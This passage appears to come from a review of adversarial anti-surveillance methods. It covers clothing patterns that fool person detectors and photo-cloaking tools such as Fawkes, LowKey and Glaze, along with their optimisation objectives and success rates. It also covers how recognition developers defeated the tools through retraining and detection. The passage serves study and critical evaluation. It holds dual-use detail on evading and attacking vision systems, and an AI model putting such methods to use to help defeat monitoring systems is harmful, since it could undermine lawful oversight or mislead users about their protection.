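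The shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and within 20 degrees of straight ahead. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view. Beyond 7 metres, the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down cut success to 32% because it hid part of the shirt.

Evading detection in 57% of frames also gives a wearer less protection than it may seem, because a camera records many frames and may need to detect the person in only one. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all of ten frames would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The real chance is higher because frames taken close together look alike, but the figure doesn't mean that 57% of wearers would pass unseen. The researchers also counted a person as detected only when the detector's score reached 0.7. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, which would catch more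 people in the T-shirts but also produce more false alarms.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook put patterns on posters and clothes, including a much-photographed sweater, to attack a range of object detectors. They had full access to some of the detectors but not others. The patterns lowered the detectors' scores for the presence of an object, and the team designed some of them against several detectors at once.

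Later work covered the whole garment so that the pattern would work from different angles. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, designed a pattern that can fill cloth of any shape, and sewed it into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds a more natural-looking camouflage out of small tiles, tests it on a simulated 3D body, and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several person detectors. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested one set of clothes against a number of specialised defences, both in software and in front of a camera, and the clothes defeated several. Neural networks are still vulnerable to patterns that specialists design for them, ten years after the spectacle frames.

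### The patterns go on sale

In 2019, the hacker and designer Kate Rose launched the Adversarial Fashion line. The garments carry imitation number plates, which are meant to make automatic plate readers record a shirt as a car. Their purpose is to fill the operator's database with junk rather than to hide the wearer, so they are closer to data poisoning than to evasion. Rose told Digital Trends (2019) that the shirts "may not work in a couple of years".

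Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian label Cap_able, began developing her designs in the same year, as a student in New York. The label sells colourful knitwear for up to $770. According to Dezeen's *Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans*, a YOLO detector either missed people in the clothes or labelled them as dogs, zebras or giraffes. Dezeen describes the collection as a way to deceive face recognition software, but that test involved detecting whole figures, not faces. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the clothes protect from all sides when the entire body is in the frame, but that cameras can still recognise someone when only the face is visible.

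Many garments meant to defeat detectors were on sale in 2026. The German designer Simon Weckert sells a short-sleeved shirt called Digital Camouflage. He designed it by showing patterns to a detector and adjusting them until it no longer found the person. Bill Swearingen, a former chief intelligence officer who runs a security meetup in Kansas City, presented a label called noRecognition at the Def Con security conference that August. He told Fast Company Middle East in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me". He wants to find one pattern that works on many models, and has run 31.7 million digital tests on 11 of them. A crowdfunding campaign with a target of $5,000 raised more than $40,000.

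Independent tests of these products are few and small. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter walked past an Imou home security camera that sends a phone alert when it detects a person. Clothing from two brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI, prevented the alert. Infrared-blocking glasses did not, but they stopped an iPhone from recognising the reporter. The review lists Cap_able among the brands tested but gives no separate result for its clothes. A second program, which estimates the position of a person's limbs, still detected the reporter in clothes that had prevented the alert. A writer for Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reproduced Weckert's result with a detector that runs in a web browser. The detector missed the man in the shirt, although it was working well enough to find the people far behind him.

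These checks show that some of the clothes have some effect outside their makers' studios. But each check used only one or two detectors, and none included a count of repeated trials. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the clothes on sale against a current commercial face recogniser, the kind of system many buyers probably have in mind.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea cool but worried that it was "mostly security theater". He argued that there is no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even clothes that test well may not work against the next version of the software. He did not want people to rely on them by mistake.

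His post also quotes the usual defence, from a commentator named Bell, who agrees that "none of these products are tried and tested" but values fashion as "a visible sign of resistance". Didero makes a similar case in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), describing her clothes as objects that "embody an ethical position". Protest is a good reason to buy such clothes, but it doesn't answer Schneier's concern about buyers who expect to be invisible. A shop that advertises a garment as a disguise should have to show test results, even if the garment succeeds as a protest.

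### How developers adapted

Covid-19 gave developers a strong reason to make their algorithms recognize masked faces. In July 2020, NIST published a test of 89 pre-pandemic face recognition algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. The best algorithms failed to match two pictures of the same person about 0.3% of the time without a mask and about 5% of the time with one. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked faces. By the end of the year, NIST had tested newer algorithms, the best of which failed between 2.4% and 5% of the time. Some developers had cut their error rates by up to a factor of ten.

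The results for those masks show that when a disguise becomes common, developers have both a commercial reason to deal with it and plenty of examples to train on. Harvey's advice to protesters in 2020 to "just wear a mask" was therefore already losing some of its value that year, at least for people who left their eyes uncovered. A pattern that a few hundred people wear may escape developers' attention for longer. But nobody had designed those masks to fool a network, so we can't infer from the results how quickly developers could counter a computed pattern.

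Developers say much less about patterned clothes. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that when Cap_able's knitwear was in the news in 2023, the face recognition company NtechLab responded that its technology worked anyway. That is plausible for software that only needs the face, but the claim comes from a company that sells the technology.

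Petrelli and colleagues provide better evidence. Newer models had identified many more people in the snoods and goggles. The researchers then added 3,000 strangers to the database of 39 people and reran one of the best of those models, using a single configuration throughout. The table gives the share of white participants that the model identified.

| Disguise | 39 people in the database | About 3,000 more |
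|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 50% | 24% |

When more faces are added to the database, the right photograph is usually still the closest match for a bare face. A disguise moves the embedding away from that photograph, and a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger with a similar embedding. The newer software therefore regained less accuracy against disguises than the test with 39 people suggested, and a search through millions of faces might be harder still. The goggles worked even better in the smaller groups, where identification fell from 67% to 11% for brown participants and from 38% to 12% for Black participants. But when the software fails to identify people in goggles, it may still mistake them for someone else, and the added faces increase the number of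 innocent people it could pick.

An operator can also identify people without using their faces. In Petrelli and colleagues' first trial, with 14 people, recognition was poor when the camera was high in the corner of a hall or above a door in an unevenly lit corridor, even when people wore some of the disguises that failed at a well-lit gate. For such places, they suggest gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk and works with low-resolution video. FarSight, a system that researchers at Michigan State University presented in 2023, combines face, gait and body shape to identify people at long range. Other methods compare clothes and posture. A shirt with a one-off pattern could make its wearer easier to follow from one camera to the next, especially if noRecognition gives every customer a different pattern, as it promises.

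### Who really moves second

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that evasion favours the wearer, who moves second. Sharif and colleagues' work on spectacle frames shows how strong this position can be. Besides networks they could inspect, they attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely names for any uploaded picture, with a score for each. Their program started with 25 random pairs of digital glasses and used the service's responses to improve them. It achieved all four impersonations they tried, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries, and Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month. The experiment shows the value of feedback, but they never printed these glasses, so it doesn't show whether a printed pair would fool the service when photographed.

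A pedestrian gets no such output from a street camera. The closest measurement of this disadvantage comes from Xu and colleagues' digital tests, in which they varied the detector the program could use while designing the shirt.

| Detectors used to design the pattern | Success against YOLOv2 | Success against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone | 74% | 61% |
| Both, lowering the average score | 60% | 32% |
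| Both, concentrating on the harder one | 53% | 47% |
| Only the other detector | 13% | 10% |

The last row comes closest to the situation of someone who buys a shirt without knowing what software the camera uses. Thys and colleagues' square of random noise also made their detector miss about 13% of people, so on this rough comparison the computed shirt was no better against an unfamiliar detector than a meaningless pattern. Designing the shirt for both detectors recovered much of the loss, but only because the target was one of the two. Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, says in Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* that many of these designs fool one algorithm and fail on any other.

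Guetta's makeup is the main exception, since it transferred very well to a recogniser that the researchers had not used to design it. The newer work on clothes that fool several detectors also gives some reason to expect better transfer than in 2019. A disguise can therefore still work when the wearer has no access to the system, but the wearer can't tell whether it is working and may only learn that it failed when the police visit.

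Swearingen has tried to regain access to the software his patterns target. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about his research platform, his 11 test models include some that he extracted from cameras in commercial use. If so, he can test patterns against the real software as often as he likes, and his customers can wear patterns designed against that version until the cameras are updated. He also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them, but operators can still train on saved video of anyone who wears one in public.

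## 2020–2021: altered photographs against face recognition

Face recognition systems search collections of named photographs, many of which come from social media. In 2020 and 2021, two groups of university researchers released free tools that people could use to alter their pictures before posting them. A company that copied the altered pictures would have misleading reference photographs, and people would not have to wear anything to mislead the system.

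Computer scientists at the University of Chicago released the first tool in July 2020 and named it Fawkes, after the Guy Fawkes mask in the graphic novel *V for Vendetta*. Doctoral students Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan led the project. They wanted to counter companies such as Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web without consent to build a face recognition service. UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* notes that Fawkes has no effect on systems built from legitimately obtained pictures. It therefore can't protect anyone from a police search of mugshots.

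### How Fawkes makes a cloak

Fawkes first computes an embedding of the user's face with a surrogate network. It does the same for a random selection of other people's faces from public datasets and picks the one least like the user's as a target. Then it adjusts the pixels of the user's photograph to bring its embedding as close as possible to the target's, within a limit on visible change:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ over x′, subject to DSSIM(x, x′) ≤ ρ

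Here x is the original photograph, x′ the cloaked one, t a photograph of the target person, and f the surrogate network. DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, estimates how different two pictures look to a person. In version 0.3.1, the perturbation budget ρ ranged from 0.002 on the weakest setting to 0.008 on the strongest.

When a street camera later photographs the user, the embedding of that ordinary picture is in the normal place for the user's face. The embeddings the company has stored under the user's name are somewhere else, so the software should match the picture to another person.

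The Chicago team reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how the company trained its model. The rate stayed above 80% when the company also had some unaltered photographs. The team reported 100% success against three commercial services, Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. By 3 August 2020, the tool had been downloaded nearly 100,000 times.

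The cloaks were easier to see than the team had hoped. A New York Times reporter found very noticeable anomalies in a few photographs, according to The Next Web (2020). The team blamed the distortions partly on unusual pictures in a public dataset and updated the software. But *Oriole* (2021), a paper that attacks Fawkes, found obvious damage in a set of 54 high-resolution portraits, including wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots. The changes were hard to see only in small pictures. People who dislike how they look in a cloaked portrait may choose a weaker setting or post the original, which reduces their protection.

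### LowKey and a harder test

The second tool, *LowKey*, came from the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) argued that the Chicago team had tested Fawkes against the wrong kind of system. Those tests assumed that a company trains a model on each person's photographs, whereas large services use an already trained network and compare embeddings. The Chicago team had also tested the commercial services with a collection of only 50 images, and had counted only whether the top match was correct. In a police search, a person who drops from first place to tenth can still be identified.

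Cherepanova and colleagues also complained that Fawkes had no app for ordinary users. This was unfair, because the Chicago team had released Mac and PC versions in 2020, before LowKey appeared.

LowKey doesn't aim for a target person. It pushes the embedding of the cloaked photograph as far as it can from the original's:

maximise (1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

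The sum runs over n = 4 surrogate networks, so the cloak has to work on all of them. A is face detection and alignment, which LowKey includes in its calculation. G is a slight blur, and the second term rewards cloaks that still work after blurring. This favours smooth changes over fine speckle that a company could filter out. LPIPS is another estimate of visible difference, and α sets its weight.

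Cherepanova and colleagues ran the test on FaceScrub, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, and cloaked the stored pictures of 100 of its 530 people. For Amazon's service, they also added about a million photographs of other people. The table shows the share of new, unaltered pictures that each service identified correctly.

| Search | Stored photographs unaltered | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
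|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first guess | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first guess | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes made the services' first guess somewhat less accurate, but it barely hindered an investigator willing to look through 50 candidates. LowKey defeated both services almost completely, even though its makers had no access to either company's network. This is very strong evidence that a cloak could work against commercial software in use at the time. The result also makes LowKey the better tool for judging whether cloaks keep working over time.

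### Clearview's reply

Within weeks of Fawkes's release, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told The New York Times that it did not seem to work against his company's system. TechSpot's *University of Chicago researchers are building a tool to protect your pictures* quotes him as saying that, with so many unaltered photographs online, it was "almost certainly too late to perfect a technology like Fawkes". He also suggested that Clearview could use the tool to get better at recognising altered images.

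Ton-That had an interest in saying so, and the press accounts include no test results from Clearview. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, rejected both arguments. In UChicago News, he said that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt Clearview's model because the company wouldn't know which of a person's photographs were cloaked. He said the billions of existing pictures were irrelevant because most were of other people, and each user's cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber that user's old ones.

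### Training on the tools' own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried what Ton-That had suggested, and it worked. They also used photographs from FaceScrub, and ran 20 trials, each with a different celebrity as the tool user and both tools on their strongest settings. In each trial, they cloaked the 70% of that celebrity's photographs that were stored and kept the other 30% unaltered as test pictures. The other 529 people's photographs stayed unaltered.

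The first test used WebFace, an older network that Fawkes 0.3 had used as its surrogate. Its error rate was 55% to 77% for people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for people who had not. So the cloaks worked well when the company had done nothing to prepare for them.

Next, the researchers ran photographs of 265 other celebrities through the tools, which gave them cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same people, all with known names. They fine-tuned WebFace to give both versions the same name, then tested it on users whose photographs it had not trained on. Its error rate for these users was no higher than for anyone else, so the tools no longer protected them. The retrained network also resisted both tools on a second collection of more than 11,000 pictures of 150 celebrities.

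Zhao had overlooked that a company can download the tool and make as many labelled examples as it needs, instead of learning from the cloaked photographs it finds online. It can do this without the source code, by running photographs through the tool. Keeping the tool secret would prevent this, but then the public couldn't use it.

The company's task is also easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which developers train a network on perturbed inputs to make it more robust. An attacker can normally respond by computing a new perturbation against the improved network, but the cloaks on photographs already online can't change.

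Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector to tell cloaked photographs from ordinary ones. They trained it on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others, where it was correct 99.8% of the time. Its precision (the share of flagged pictures that were cloaked) and recall (the share of cloaked pictures that it flagged) were also 99.8%. A detector trained only on Fawkes cloaks also recognised LowKey's, with 99.4% accuracy. A company could use such a detector to discard the cloaked pictures and keep any unaltered ones of the same person.

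The researchers add that police might take an interest in people who use cloaks. The detector would be much less reliable for that purpose than 99.8% suggests, because half of the pictures in the test were cloaked. If only one in a thousand photographs online were cloaked, a million photographs would include 1,000 cloaked ones. The detector would flag 998 of them, along with about 2,000 ordinary photographs at the same error rate, so two out of three flagged photographs would be false alarms. These errors matter much more to a person who falls under suspicion than to a company that only discards the flagged pictures.

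### Waiting for a better network

A company that has never heard of cloaks may also defeat them by switching to a different network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on several networks not trained to resist cloaks, including MagFace, a face recognition network from March 2021, and CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers fine-tuned on faces. Fawkes 1.0, a major update to the cloaking tool, came out in April 2021.

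| Network | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Works | Works | Works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Works | Works |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Works (100% error) | Works |
| MagFace | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails (16% error) |

The original Fawkes worked only against the network its cloaks were computed on. Fawkes 1.0 did better, and worked perfectly against its new surrogate network, Celeb1M. LowKey failed only against the fine-tuned CLIP model, and even there it raised the error rate somewhat above the roughly 8% measured without cloaks.

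The researchers conclude that a company can just wait for better networks. They are probably right, but their results support this less directly than they suggest. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so neither tool failed against a later invention. CLIP also needed more than ordinary fine-tuning, which made it accurate on faces but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. To get both accuracy and resistance, the researchers averaged the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, giving the fine-tuned one a weight of 0.6. A company that knew nothing about LowKey might not have chosen that mixture.

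Another of their experiments tests the effect of time better. They computed perturbations for photographs of everyday objects on four networks available in 2015, then tried the altered photographs on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified only 8% of them correctly, compared with 49% for one from May 2018 and 57% for one from October 2020. The perturbations tended to lose their effect as networks improved, although one network from 2019 scored only 26%.

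A company may hesitate to adopt a more resistant network if it is less accurate for the great majority of people, who don't use cloaks. The fine-tuned CLIP model was correct on 92% of ordinary pictures, against 96.6% for MagFace. But the company can use both. In one version the researchers tested, the system runs MagFace first and uses the resistant network only when MagFace's best match is weak. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed the second check, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's.

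### Why a better cloak comes too late

Security researchers often describe an attack as a game with fixed moves. The usual game for poisoning has one round, in which the user alters some photographs, the company trains a model on them, and the user wins if the model fails on a new picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that real companies keep collecting photographs, so they describe a game with many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photographs with the best cloak then available, and the company adds them to those it already has.

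Suppose in round 5 the company finds a method that works despite all the cloaks from rounds 1 to 3. It can then build its system using only the photographs from those three rounds. Even an excellent cloak in round 6 doesn't help the user, because it protects only photographs that the company no longer needs. To protect the user, a cloak has to withstand every method that anyone develops for as long as the user's face stays recognisable.

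An invented example with embeddings of two numbers shows how little it takes to lose. The company stores a cloaked photograph of Alice and an ordinary photograph of Bob, a stranger. A camera then takes a new picture of Alice, whose embedding is (1, 2). With the company's old network, Alice's cloaked photograph is at (9, 8) and Bob's photograph is at (4, 6). The distances from the new picture are:

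- to Alice's cloaked photograph: √(8² + 6²) = 10
- to Bob's photograph: √(3² + 4²) = 5

Bob is nearer, so the software gives the wrong name and the cloak has worked. The company could now get the right answer in two ways.

| Change | Nearest stored photograph of Alice | Distance to Alice | Distance to Bob | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 8), cloaked | 10 | 5 | Bob |
| A friend posts one unaltered photograph of Alice | (2, 2), unaltered | 1 | 5 | Alice |
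| The company installs a newer network | (3, 2), cloaked | 2 | 5 | Alice |

In the last row, the file is unchanged, but the new network places it much closer to Alice's real face. (A new network would also move the other two points, but the example leaves them in place to keep the arithmetic simple.) In the middle row, it makes no difference whether Alice has one cloaked photograph online or a thousand, because the software looks only for the nearest photograph. Zhao's hope that cloaked pictures would outnumber old ones makes more sense for a model trained on each person's photographs, where all of them affect the result.

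In the experiments, as in the example, a single unaltered picture was enough to break the protection. Upgrading the tool didn't restore it either. Fawkes 1.0 alone caused a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, but the rate was only 6% when half of a user's photographs carried the old Fawkes 0.3 cloak. A company could also collect only photographs from before the first cloaking tools and still identify most people for years.

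This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that the two sides are in an arms race. A company that has already copied the old photographs can keep them, and an improved tool can't alter those copies. Wenger told MIT Technology Review that Fawkes was in a "cat-and-mouse arms race", and she is right about the software, which the Chicago team could improve after a failure.

The argument is weakest for people with no unaltered pictures online, such as children, whose faces will also change more over the next ten years than an adult's. A cloak that works for six months may also be enough for someone who only needs to stay unidentified that long. The researchers mention one possible improvement, a tool that gives each user a secret random variation, so that a company couldn't learn to undo one person's cloak by studying another's. Nobody had managed to design such a tool, and the researchers point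 out that it would still fail if a better network were developed.

Because the protection is short-lived and the company's network is secret, users can't tell whether a cloak still works. The researchers therefore warn of a "false sense of security". Someone who trusts the cloak might post a photograph they would otherwise have kept private, and end up with less privacy than before. Other researchers later made the same argument about artworks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can solve the problem. That fits their evidence, since a law could require a company to delete photographs it already has.

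### What happened at Microsoft

The Chicago team had to deal with a change in a commercial service within months. In January 2021, two security students, Janssen and Carton, tested Fawkes 0.3.1 on Microsoft's Azure Face for their paper *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (2021). They took 101 photographs of one of themselves, trained Azure on cloaked versions of 70, and tested it on the other 31. Azure identified him in all 31, whatever the strength of the cloak.

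The cloaks lowered Azure's average confidence from 96.6% with unaltered photographs to 88.9% with the middle setting and 79.3% with the strongest, but never enough to change its answer. Although the test involved only one person, a tool with a claimed success rate of 100% should not have failed every time.

In a statement posted on the Fawkes site on 28 January and quoted by Janssen and Carton, the Chicago team reported a significant change to Azure's model. The team wrote that, besides general improvements to the model, its experiments seemed to indicate that Azure "has been trained to lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in circulation. Wenger was more cautious a few months later. According to NDTV, she said that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust" to the cloaks and that "we don't know what happened."

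None of these accounts includes an explanation from Microsoft, and an ordinary upgrade would explain the facts about as well as deliberate training against Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes 0.3 failed against six networks whose developers had never trained them against it. In a paper published the same month as the team's statement, Cherepanova and colleagues reported that Azure recognised 74.2% of people despite Fawkes. The words "specific version" may mean that the team had another version that still worked. That would fit deliberate training, but a new version with a different surrogate model might also do better because it transfers better.

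Testing several different cloaking tools on Azure before and after the change would have been a good way to decide between the explanations. If Fawkes alone had lost its effect, deliberate training would be the more likely cause. Outsiders can't run this test now because they don't have access to Azure's old model. Testing the current model is also harder, since Microsoft now requires new customers to apply for access to its face recognition.

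The team responded with Fawkes 1.0. The release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) list a newer surrogate model based on ArcFace and a random choice of model for each cloak. Wenger said the updated tool fooled Azure again.

### Later tests

Newer studies mostly confirm that cloaks can lower a match score but offer unreliable protection. The largest, *Who Wore It Best?* (Merino and King, 2024), tested Fawkes on about 127,000 police-style portraits. Fawkes lowered ArcFace's match scores for all the groups studied, most of all for African American men. A commercial program was more resistant, and the weakest cloak barely affected it. The study measured how far the scores moved but not how many people a search would fail to find.

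*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) considers a company that adds each new photograph it identifies to its collection. Most tests leave the collection unchanged, which favours the tools. If the software recognises Alice just once, perhaps in an unusually clear picture, that picture becomes another reference for the next search. The researchers found that expanding the collection this way significantly reduced the protection from existing tools. The problem is the same as with the friend's unaltered photograph in the example above, except that the company finds the photograph itself.

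*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of what a thief could do with stolen embeddings, shows that Fawkes leaves a good deal of identifying information in a picture. The researchers cloaked portraits with Fawkes's middle setting, computed their embeddings, and used an image generator to turn the embeddings back into faces. MobileFace, a small recognition network suited to phones, still matched the new faces to the original people at high rates. Face recognition on phones may therefore be open to impersonation even when the stolen embeddings come from cloaked pictures.

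Fawkes was still available in early 2026, although BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) dates its last update to May 2022. It had more than 840,000 downloads by then. BGR suggests uploading a cloaked photograph and its original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because the pictures have the same clothes, pose and background, and a chatbot may not compare faces the way a face search does. A better test would use the service the user is worried about to compare the cloaked photograph with a different, unaltered picture of the user. Few people can get access to Clearview's system to try this.

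## 2022–2024: how Glaze and Nightshade alter what a model learns

In 2022 the University of Chicago lab that had built Fawkes shifted from protecting faces to protecting art. According to Chicago Magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the illustrator Kim Van Deun had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photographs of herself, and she emailed the lab to ask whether it could protect her art too. Other professional artists contacted the lab that September. The lab then built two programs for them. Glaze is meant to make an image generator learn the wrong style for one artist, and Nightshade is meant to make it learn the wrong picture for a word such as "dog".

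### Why artists wanted a tool

Stable Diffusion had just made it easy to mimic an artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a mimic needs only about 20 of the artist's pictures and less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card. The first well-known victim was the American artist Hollie Mengert. A Reddit user copied her style with a fine-tuned model and then gave the model away. *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025) describes a later model that imitates the comic artist Evan Stanley. Its developer considered commissions too expensive and offered the model as a free alternative. People had made more than 62,000 images with it.

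The Chicago team surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 24% of the artists believed it had already affected their own. More than 95% posted work online, and about half of those had removed some of it or expected to post less, although many thought this would hurt their careers. The respondents were probably more worried than artists in general, because artists' organisations helped distribute the survey, including one that was raising money to fight AI art. But they did face a dilemma, since mimics download the same pictures that bring in commissions.

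The researchers designed and wrote the software. The artists told them how much visible damage was acceptable, passed the surveys on to colleagues and judged the results. One of the closest collaborators was Karla Ortiz, a concept artist and the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI art companies.

### How Glaze makes a cloak

Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly on artworks, even when the changes were highly visible. A face recogniser's embedding mostly describes identity, so almost any shift in it changes who the face appears to be. An image generator's encoder has to preserve enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including its objects, layout and colours. A cloak that shifts all of this uses most of its perturbation budget on features other than the style the artist needs to protect.

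Glaze gets an image generator to separate the style from the rest of the picture:

1. The program compares the artist's work with 1,119 candidate styles, such as impressionist painting by Monet. It sorts the candidates by distance from the artist's own style, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and chooses one at random.
2. Stable Diffusion redraws the artwork in the chosen style while keeping the subject and composition much the same. This copy stays on the artist's computer.
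3. The program perturbs the original so that its features, the numbers the encoder produces, move towards those of the copy.

The last step minimises this quantity:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the artwork, δ the perturbation, T the target style, Ω(x, T) the redrawn copy and Φ the encoder. LPIPS, which LowKey also uses, estimates how visible the change is. The second term is zero as long as the change stays within the budget p, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it.

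An invented example shows why the redrawn copy is useful. Suppose an encoder describes each picture with only two numbers, the first for its subject and the second for its style. The artwork is at (5, 1), its redrawn copy is at (5, 9), and an unrelated painting in the target style is at (12, 9). The budget allows a move of 4 units. If the program moves the artwork towards the copy, the artwork ends up at (5, 5), and its style changes by the full 4 units. If the program moves it towards the unrelated painting instead, the artwork ends up at about (7.6, 4.0), and its style changes by only about 3 units.

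Shan and colleagues argue that a fairly small shift in the features can be enough because an image generator has no threshold to cross. Every shift changes its output a little, whereas a weak cloak may fail to prevent a face match. A realistic portrait with a few thick Van Gogh brushstrokes may already be useless to someone who wanted a convincing imitation.

In the team's tests, a cloak took 1.2 minutes to compute on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Januseva and Zarina, working without a suitable graphics card, needed two to three hours per picture. After the release, the team learned that many artists work mainly on mobile devices. In August 2023, it launched WebGlaze, an invitation-only service that computes cloaks on rented servers.

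### What the artists judged

The team recreated the mimicry with pictures by four living and 195 historical artists. Each living artist supplied 26 to 34 unpublished works, which the base models could not have been trained on. The researchers fine-tuned one model per artist, then used it to generate new pictures. They also uploaded artworks to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images.

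For 13 of the artists, human judges compared four generated pictures with four originals and rated how well the protection had worked on a five-level scale. The table shows how often they chose "successful" or "very successful", the top two levels. All the cloaks had a budget of 0.05.

| Model | Artists | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Living | 4.6% | 94.3% |
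| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Living | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |
| scenario.gg | Living | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| scenario.gg | Historical | 7.2% | 92.1% |

For DALL·E-mega, an older and weaker open model, judges called the protection successful in almost a third of cases where there was no protection, presumably because the model's pictures were poor. A high score therefore means that the imitation failed, either because its style was wrong or because it was a bad picture. The difference matters little to an artist who only wants mimicry to fail, but the scores don't show how often a model learned the intended false style.

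The judges were mostly artists with a personal interest in a tool like this, and they were asked directly about its success. But the unprotected Stable Diffusion pictures scored only 4% or 5%, so the judges did not approve everything. The scenario.gg result is also valuable because the team did not know what model or training method the service used.

Artists were willing to accept more damage than the researchers expected. More than 92% said they would post pictures cloaked with a budget of 0.05, and nearly a third said they would accept a budget of 0.2, which makes the changes obvious. The higher budget raised the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%, so there was little reason to use it in these tests.

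Cloaks still worked more than 90% of the time when the mimic's encoder differed from the one Glaze had used. They also worked 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of the training pictures were cloaked. A fine-tuned generator learns from all the pictures together, so partial cloaking works much better here than in face search, where a single unaltered photograph can undo the protection.

The mixed test is less reassuring for an established artist. If an artist has 300 old pictures online and adds 100 cloaked ones, a mimic who picks 20 at random has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of avoiding every cloak. But a mimic who sorts the gallery by date can choose 20 pictures from before Glaze existed. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that older work leaves established artists exposed. They also tested several ways to remove or resist the cloaks and reported that Glaze still protected artists more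 than 85% of the time, which other researchers later disputed.

### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Mist, released in 2023 by the Psyker Group, is designed to spoil a model's imitations of an artist's work rather than change their style. It adds faint traces of a high-contrast repeating pattern to each artwork, and a model trained on the altered images starts to reproduce the pattern. Hönig and colleagues classify Mist, like Glaze, as an attack on the encoder, but Mist pulls every artwork towards the same pattern, whereas Glaze pulls each one towards a redrawn copy of itself. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) instead describes Mist as an attack on the denoising process. Differences between versions of the software may explain the disagreement.

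DreamBooth is a fine-tuning method that can teach a model someone's appearance from a handful of photographs. Anti-DreamBooth, from VinAI Research in Vietnam, attacks the denoiser by searching for a perturbation that maximises its prediction error, ‖ε − ε̂‖². Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so a perturbation computed for the original model may stop working. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate model and adjusting the perturbation to increase the surrogate's error.

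### An independent comparison

Januseva and Zarina, at the University of Latvia, compared Glaze, Nightshade and Mist on the same 20 unpublished digital portraits by Januseva. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on eight versions of the set using LoRA, a method that needs little computing power and leaves most of the model unchanged. Seventy-one people, 45 of them artists, rated how closely the new pictures resembled the originals and said whether they would agree to use each level of protection.

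| Protection | Similarity to the originals | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | – |
| Glaze, default | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| Glaze, high | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| Nightshade | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| Nightshade and Glaze | 42.9% | 47.9% |
| Mist, low | 33.3% | 76.1% |
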